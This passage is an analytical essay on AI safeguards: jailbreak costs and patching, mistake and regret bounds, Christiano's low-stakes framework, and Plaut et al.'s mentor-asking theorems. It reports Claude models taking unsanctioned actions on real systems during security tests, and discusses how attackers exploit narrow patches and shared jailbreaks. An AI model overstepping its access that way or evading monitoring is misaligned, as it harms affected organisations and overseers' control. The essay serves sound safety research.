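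The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives more detail on OpenAI's safeguards after release. Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers as they occur. AI agents and human reviewers then look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons work or unauthorised copying of the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that judges one request at a time can't do. OpenAI gives some stronger capabilities only to vetted security experts and life scientists. It investigates any safeguard breach, even a harmless one, and discloses it publicly where it considers that possible and appropriate.

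These measures don't lower the failure rate on any particular request, but they can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. As an invented example, suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then succeeds only about 2% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts they would eventually succeed. They would need about 50 accounts on average to succeed, so it matters whether the developers can link accounts. OpenAI's description doesn't establish how often its reviewers catch an attacker in time.

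### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

One view is that only worst-case guarantees matter against attackers, because attackers look for whatever the developers missed. The software experiments support part of this argument, since they show that blocking a known attack is weak evidence that the next one will fail. Some people also have strong motives to keep looking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and notes that people have found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models.

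But this evidence doesn't give developers a worst-case guarantee. Nobody has a useful mistake bound for a large language model, and a model that refused every request would be useless. Developers who fully accept the argument might have to withhold dangerous capabilities or limit them to vetted users.

The opposing view is that attackers have limited time and money, so developers can protect a system by making attacks slow and expensive and by patching quickly. The hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's prices supports this, as does Davies's report that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was fairly pessimistic until recently about whether effective defences were possible. FAR.AI has also helped with this kind of patching, reporting in *Scaling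 Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

The strength of the cost argument depends on the price of the next jailbreak after a patch. If every new jailbreak costs $14,000 and the developers patch each one within a day, continuous access costs an attacker $14,000 a day, or about $470 a day if patches take a month. But FAR.AI's prices are for finding a first jailbreak. If patches are as narrow as many of those in the software experiments, an attacker may only need to change the old attack slightly, and the next jailbreak could cost almost nothing.

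Sharing also lowers the price per person. A $14,000 jailbreak costs $14 each if a thousand people split the price, and nothing for anyone who finds it on a forum. Quick patching limits how many people can use the attack before it stops working, but it can't undo harm already done.

Attackers can also switch to another model. If a weaker competitor can give the same dangerous help and costs $58 to break, spending more on the stronger model's safeguards protects its developer from being the source of the harm but may do little for potential victims.

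## Is a bounded number of mistakes enough when one can be a disaster?

A mistake bound of 20 allows 20 rude answers or 20 sets of working instructions for a weapon. A PAC guarantee also limits only how often a system fails. Both count every failure as equally bad, and both assume that the system and its developers can carry on afterwards.

### Failures that arrive before the patch

The filter's mistake bound assumes that the developers patch each failure before the next request arrives. Suppose instead that each patch takes effect a day after the first failure it fixes, and that the service handles a million requests a day. An attacker who finds a request that gets through can keep sending it until the patch takes effect. If all the day's requests are copies of it, the filter fails a million times. If this happens before each of 20 patches, the filter will have failed 20 million times by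 the time it is perfect.

In general, if up to k requests arrive between a failure and its patch, counting the failure itself, a mistake bound of M becomes a limit of M × k failures. Patching within an hour would lower the filter's limit to about 830,000. The developers could also block all requests after each failure until it is patched. That would bring the limit back to 20, but users might be without the service for 20 days.

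Both remedies require developers to notice failures quickly, which they don't always do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

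### Small risks that add up

Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time it acts. Its chance of getting through a million actions without one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

Over ten million actions, the chance of avoiding any failure falls to about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a million actions without a failure, the risk per action would have to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is that low.

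A mistake bound gives some protection because it limits the number of chances for a disaster. If each failure independently has a 1% chance of being disastrous, the filter has an 82% chance of getting through its 20 failures without a disaster. If each has a 10% chance, that falls to 12%. But if patches take a day and there are 20 million failures, even a one-in-a-million chance per failure makes a disaster almost certain.

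### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described when it is enough to patch an AI system after it makes mistakes. He called a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

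The formal version considers T decisions and measures how good the results are by a number, the utility. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as intended at every later step. Two more quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ is the largest difference that any one output can make to Uₜ.
- k is the retraining delay, meaning that a system can learn from the data up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

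The goal is a system whose total utility falls short of an *aligned* system's, one that always behaves as intended, by at most an amount on the order of

ρ · k · √T.

If no decision can cost more than $1 and the developers retrain after every decision, the shortfall over a million decisions is on the order of $1,000. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, it is on the order of $1 million, as much as if every decision were wrong. Over 100 million decisions, the same delay costs on the order of $10 million out of a possible $100 million, so the average loss per decision eventually shrinks. But if one decision can destroy $1 billion, the limit on the shortfall over a million decisions is $1 trillion even without a delay.

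The argument that retraining can achieve this goal works one decision at a time.

1. Compare a system that behaves as intended from step t onwards with one that does so only from step t + 1. They differ in a single decision, so their expected utilities differ by at most ρ.
2. Add up these differences over all T steps. The intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is the total shortfall.
3. That sum is a form of regret. If the developers can measure Uₜ and keep training on each decision as it arises, standard results limit the regret to the order of ρk√T, provided that the loss function is convex and the system is learning to match a fixed target.

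Like a mistake bound, a regret bound of this kind still holds when the inputs shift. When users start sending new kinds of request, the system may do badly until it learns from them, but low stakes keep the harm during that period small. So the developers don't have to anticipate difficult requests.

Christiano acknowledged that the third step isn't a proof for neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex. He expected a similar bound to hold if ordinary training can easily find a good model. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones weren't. The developers also can't measure Uₜ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts nobody will learn for years. He saw this measurement problem as the main remaining difficulty, and had chosen the low-stakes case partly to isolate it. A model that is always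 retrained on new requests never has to guess far beyond its experience, but whoever scores its answers must still judge unfamiliar ones correctly.

Low stakes also don't make a system safe. A society could have so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and AI systems could still do great damage if people didn't understand what the steps added up to.

### When a single decision can be a catastrophe

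Christiano roughly divided the alignment problem into the low-stakes case and the handling of catastrophes. He had worked on the second part earlier, in a 2016 model that defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. In this model, a judge can examine any record of what a system saw and did and decide whether it was catastrophic. The judge is available during training but not in real use, where there may be no time to ask. A single catastrophic record in real use counts as complete failure, so retraining afterwards doesn't help.

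The judge can also assess invented records, so developers can look for catastrophic behaviour before the system makes its first real decision. In 2018 Christiano discussed three ways to improve worst-case performance: training on failures that an adversary finds, proving properties of the system mathematically, and examining its internal workings. All three allow the system to make ordinary mistakes, but not catastrophic ones. This is easier than being right on every input, but a red team still has to find every kind of catastrophic failure. Redwood Research tried the first approach with its injury classifier, and its testers were still finding failures after the last patch.

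### Asking for help before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that someone is available in real use. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore a product:

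μ₁ × μ₂ × ... × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's own. The regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should both approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk of catastrophe to approach zero. This is much stricter than ordinary low regret, which only requires the average regret per round to approach zero. With a regret of √T over a million rounds, that average is one in a thousand. If that were the risk of catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through all of them would be about e^(−1000). To meet the stricter target, the agent must take the planned length of the run into account and be more cautious in longer runs.

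They also assume that similar situations call for similar actions, which they call *local generalization*. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in another situation, x′. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe may then differ from the mentor's by at most

L × the distance between x and x′,

where L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know.

Even with this assumption, an agent can't be both safe and independent in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause one. This is true even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

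Their construction divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into, say, 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises towards the middle, where it reaches one in 20,000, the most that L = 1 allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the completely safe action can differ between sections without violating local generalization, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the rest.

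An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns about no more than 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding disaster is about one in 77,000. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid disaster at least 61% of the time. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds.

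### How a few questions can be enough

The construction works because the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in any other. This can't happen under the positive theorem's assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, which determines the best mistake bound. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smoothed*, meaning that an opponent chooses the probability distribution each situation is drawn from but can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region.

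The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy and usually follows a policy sampled according to the weights. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how often the agent makes mistakes. The second part limits the harm from each mistake. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in some situation within distance r of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor. A wrong action can therefore add at most L × r to the risk.

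When a single number describes each situation, the number of mistakes over T rounds grows like T^(1/3), but the extra risk from each mistake shrinks like T^(−2/3), so the total extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of one in 10,000, or 1% in total, and it asks for help about 100,000 times.

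### When actions can't be undone

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In practice, an agent's actions affect which situations it faces next, and it also has tasks to complete. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to environments that the agent can change permanently and that nobody resets.

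The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Some earlier theories avoid this problem by judging the agent only on the states it reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because nothing it does there makes any difference. The 2025 paper instead gives the agent and the mentor the same starting state and compares the rewards each collects.

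The proof builds a safe agent from an ordinary learner in three steps. The threshold filter, with its mistake bound of 20, shows how the first two work.

1. The ordinary learner sees the correct answer after every request. Now let it see the answer only when it asks, which it does for a random 10% of requests. A failure can repeat about ten times before a question catches it, so the expected number of mistakes over a million requests rises to at most 200.
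2. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that wrongly allowing a request carries a chance of disaster no greater than its distance from the right threshold. Let the filter also ask whenever the mentor hasn't given the answer it is about to give for some score within 0.0001. Each mistake then adds a risk of at most one in 10,000, and 200 mistakes add at most 2%. This takes on the order of 20,000 more questions.
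3. The last step leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, the limit on its extra risk holds for every allowed choice of payoffs at once. The proof chooses payoffs that represent the chances of moving from one state to another, and uses them to show that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Even with infinitely many possible states, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps in which it asks approaches zero. The first step also shows that infrequent asking has much the same effect as slow patching, since in both cases the learner repeats a mistake until it gets the correct answer.

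### What the agent needs from its mentor

These guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If each of the mentor's actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the mentor has only a 37% chance of taking a million actions without one, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

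Local generalization is harder to check. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries a similar risk of cancer to a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the X-rays would have to place those two spots far apart. The agent needs a reliable way to tell how unfamiliar a situation is, but it doesn't need the description itself. Without an assumption like local generalization, every mistake could be fatal, and the 2024 paper proves that no agent can then be safe while asking rarely, even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed situations.

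The assumption seems doubtful for text, where a small change in wording can matter a lot. Attackers would also look for requests that the system would classify as familiar but that need a different answer.

The bounds also weaken quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With ten numbers instead of one, the 2024 rates for a million rounds give an extra risk of about 52%, and the agent asks in about 72% of rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing the risk to 1% at this rate would take about 10^42 rounds. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the theorem gives no useful figure for them unless a much simpler description captures what matters for safety.

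The 2024 algorithm is also impractical to run. For a class of Littlestone dimension 20 and a million rounds, it may have to keep weights for more than 10^102 policies. The 2025 method largely avoids this problem because it can start from any learner that does well when catastrophes are impossible. For the threshold filter, that learner only has to track an interval.

### Are the stakes low today?

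Developers who rely on patching assume that no failure before the next patch will be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats reversible and irreversible threats from internal use of the company's models separately, and argues that Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from either. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

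Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

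The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

In Christiano's terms, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that ρ was small mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. Developers can carry a safeguard over to the next model, but a limit on capabilities disappears as models improve. That limit may already be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public information, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

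Stakes can be low even when failures are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its generally released models were off. That failure rate is compatible with low stakes if people can repair the damage each time, but it would be disastrous in a model that could do irreparable damage.

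Developers can also lower the stakes by limiting what a system can do before anyone checks its work. Suppose an agent that makes payments can move at most $10,000 a day, and each patch takes effect within a day of the first failure it fixes. If the agent needs 20 patches, it can misdirect at most $200,000, however many payments it makes. The cap works because the bank can enforce it even if the agent misbehaves. Harm from information is harder to limit, because no patch can take back working instructions for a weapon once a model has given them to someone.
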